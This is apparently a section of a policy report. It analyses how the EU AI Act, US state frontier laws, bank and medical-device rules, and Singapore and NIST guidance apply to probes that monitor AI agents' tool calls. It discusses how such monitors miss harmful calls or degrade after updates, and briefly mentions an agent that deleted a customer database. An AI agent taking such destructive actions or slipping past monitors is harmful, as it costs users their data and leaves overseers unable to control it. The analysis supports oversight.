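The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or certain other media. That covers nearly every model in the experiments on tool calls. Developers of such models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

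Article 53 of the Act waives the two documentation duties for a model with a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The copyright policy and the summary are still required.

The waiver doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters, so it would pass the limit after

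10^25 / (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

Alibaba trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on about 36 trillion tokens, so the leading open-weight model is probably over the limit. If so, its developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the model against cyberattack, in addition to the ordinary duties.

These duties don't require a developer to supply a probe or say which layer to read. An operator can still read the hidden states, but has to find the useful ones itself.

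### When changing a model makes someone its provider

The Act has separate tests for models and systems, and a small change can pass one and fail the other.

For models, the test is compute. A fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model only if the changes take more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10^24 operations, which puts the threshold at 10^24. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of refund conversations takes about

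6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 operations,

or about a two-millionth of the threshold. Almost no operator will ever reach it.

The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways for another company to become the provider of a high-risk system: putting its name on the system, modifying it substantially, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that uses a general office agent to rank job applicants therefore becomes a provider even if it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

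Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Steering could qualify, even though it uses no training compute. If an operator bought a high-risk agent and added a vector to make it search more often, the vector would change the agent's behaviour and possibly its declared accuracy. A probe that only records scores would be hard to call a substantial modification. A probe that blocks calls is a less clear case, because an agent that can't finish a task may perform worse than its instructions state. An operator that added such a probe as a safeguard might therefore take on all of a provider's duties.

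The operator can avoid most of this uncertainty by getting the original provider to include the monitor in its assessment. Otherwise, the operator will have to wait for guidance. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that when someone changes a model, it isn't always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes guidelines on substantial modification and the value chain that the Commission's AI Office is still developing.

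A company that becomes a provider in this way can ask the original provider for help. Since the 2026 amendments, the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

A rule on suppliers may matter more for internal signals. The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with a model, tool or service must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A company that rents an open-weight model from a host could use this rule to ask for the model's hidden states. On the present evidence, the host could fairly argue that the Act requires only access based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and that probes for tool calls haven't reached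 that point.

The duty exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models. It's hard to see how this would work for open-weight models, since thousands of companies can download one without the developer learning their names. A standard document published with the weights might have to serve as the agreement. The amendments made breaches punishable by fines, so developers have a reason to work out how to comply.

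### Declared accuracy and the duty to stop

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the provider of a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to state the accuracy in the instructions. The system must also perform consistently throughout its life and withstand attempts to manipulate it, including inputs designed to make the model fail.

The article doesn't set a minimum or specify a measure, so a provider could declare only its monitor's AUROC, which wouldn't show an operator how many bad calls get through. The duty of consistency is more useful because it gives providers a legal reason to retest after an update.

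*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards should eventually supply some of the missing detail, and a company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

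The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor how it runs. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

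A safeguard outside the weights can become compulsory through the instructions for a high-risk agent. If they tell the deployer to keep the probe running, switching it off breaks the law. The duty to follow instructions has less force for a company that builds its own agent from downloaded weights, because it writes its own instructions.

The log rule probably covers a probe's scores if the system records them automatically, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to record hidden states. A provider that wants investigators to be able to reconstruct a failure should specify what the system logs, and how long it keeps those logs, before selling it.

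### Could a probe count as human oversight?

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it runs. They must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Lawyers could disagree about whether a probe that stops an agent whenever the probe's score passes a threshold satisfies the article.

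On the reading that favours the probe, it is one of the measures that providers should build in under the article where technically feasible. No employee could have pressed a button in time to stop the PocketOS agent, so overseeing an agent requires software that pauses it. Under the article, the measures should also suit the system's autonomy, and an agent that acts in seconds needs faster ones than a program that only gives advice.

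On the opposite reading, the article lists things that a person must be able to do, and a probe that blocks a call by itself doesn't enable anyone to do them. An automatic block looks more like the "fail-safe plans" mentioned under robustness in Article 15. If the monitor misses a harmful call, no person sees it.

The second reading fits the wording better when a probe works alone. The first is convincing when the probe holds a call for a reviewer who can see the request, the tool results and the proposed arguments, and who has time to refuse. The reviewer should also be able to inspect calls the probe didn't flag, because otherwise they can oversee only the calls it flags.

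Blocking the next tool call is also not enough to halt an agent in a safe state. For example, if the agent has cancelled a customer's old booking but not yet made the new one, the harness would have to restore the old booking or alert an employee at once.

The article warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A probe could make this worse, because reviewers may assume a call with a low score is safe. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, makes the broader objection that there is no evidence that human oversight reduces risk. Fayyazi and colleagues' results can't answer this objection, because their approver was a program. A provider could test its own reviewers by planting known bad calls among their cases and counting how many they stop.

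### American laws aimed at frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

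New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

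The appliance firm only downloaded a model, so these laws don't make it a frontier developer. Fine-tuning might change that in California, because the 10^26 operations include both the original training and later changes a developer makes to an existing model. One could argue that a company becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning a large enough open model. Even then, the heaviest duties wouldn't apply to a company with less than $500 million in revenue.

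The harms that SB 53 addresses are also much larger than the deletion of a customer database. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Other laws do apply to operators. California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault. Records showing that it used a tested monitor might support a claim of reasonable care, but a log of alarms it ignored would weaken that claim.

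### Banks and medical software

Some industries had rules for models long before they had agents. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance called SR 11-7. They asked banks to have people who didn't build a model test its assumptions, to keep monitoring the model in use, and to compare its predictions with what happened. The guidance also covered models bought from vendors.

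The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A probe fits this definition better than the agent does, because it produces a number that a bank can compare with outcomes. A bank that follows this approach should validate the probe separately from the agent and have someone who didn't build the probe choose the test cases. In the EU, Article 26 lets banks meet the duty to monitor high-risk systems by complying with the governance rules in financial law.

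Medical software has a useful model for updates. A manufacturer can ask the US Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and their possible risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

Such a plan could work well for a probe's threshold. The manufacturer might commit to resetting the threshold on a fixed set of harmless cases each time it compresses the model, and to withdrawing the update if the catch rate falls below a stated level. The agency would probably not accept a plan that allowed the manufacturer to replace the model with a different one. Such plans work only where one company is responsible for the whole product, which is rarely true of an agent assembled from downloaded parts.

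### Guidance written for agents

In January 2026, Singapore published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, one of the first government frameworks specifically for agents. Under its four parts, an organisation should assess and limit the risks before it deploys an agent, make particular people accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life, and help users behave responsibly. Limiting the risks includes restricting which tools and data the agent can reach. Making people accountable includes setting points at which a person has to approve an action, especially one that is hard to reverse.

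For the appliance firm, this would mean a narrow `issue_refund` tool and an employee who approves large payments. The framework's priorities fit the evidence from reported incidents, where permissions would have prevented more harm than a probe. The framework is voluntary and doesn't replace Singapore's existing laws.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also taken a voluntary approach. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on agent security in January 2026 and launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. The initiative supports industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. A related NIST project addresses how an agent should prove its identity and permissions.

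Work on agent identity could help with monitoring even though it doesn't involve hidden states. If every tool call carried a record of which agent made it and on whose authority, a probe's developer could label unauthorised calls far more easily. A standard could also specify how a host reports a probe's score and what a harness does when the score is missing. Companies could agree on these ordinary engineering matters before anyone knows how good probes will become.

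### Should the law require internal monitoring?

None of the laws described here requires an operator to read hidden states. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to supporting such a duty, arguing that auditors who see only a model's outputs will miss problems they could find with access to its weights and activations. The proposal concerns audits, but a legislator could extend the reasoning to the daily use of high-risk agents.

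The best objection to that extension is that nobody yet knows which monitor to require. None of the four monitors Gao tested met the standard set for an alarm, and a probe can stop working after an update. Companies would install whatever satisfied the inspector and might relax better controls. A supporter could reply that the law should require a trial rather than a particular probe. A bank would have to test an internal monitor against a text-based one and publish the result, and could reject both if neither helped. This would produce missing evidence, though only from companies that can see their model's hidden states. A stricter duty could also drive operators away from hosted models, including some that make fewer mistakes.

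A second approach is to regulate results and leave the method to the company. The European Parliament and Council roughly did this in the new prohibition on intimate images. The preamble lists filters, refusal training and other safeguards, and accepts measures that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or make it sufficiently unlikely. The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further, because it holds manufacturers of defective software liable without proof of fault. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, according to The Authority Stack's *Future Proof*. The directive covers injuries and certain losses of private individuals, so a company that lost its own database couldn't claim under it.

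Rare disasters are hard for this approach to handle. An agent may run for a year without a serious failure and then delete everything, and a small operator may be unable to pay for the damage. Regulators can partly address this problem by asking for results they can measure beforehand, such as how many planted bad calls get through. They can also require insurance, or human approval for irreversible calls.

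NIST and Singapore take the third approach, voluntary standards, which suits a field where the evidence changes every few months. But careless operators are the least likely to follow voluntary advice, and fraudsters won't follow it at all. Defenders can reply that large customers and insurers often require standards that the law leaves optional. Standards can also be slow to develop, as the missed European deadlines show.

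For now, the strongest case is for a duty on results where a bad tool call could do serious harm. An operator could use a probe if tests on its own agent showed that the probe helped, but would get no credit for one that didn't. The operator could also meet the duty without a probe by narrowing the agent's permissions or delaying deletions by 48 hours, either of which is enough for many agents.
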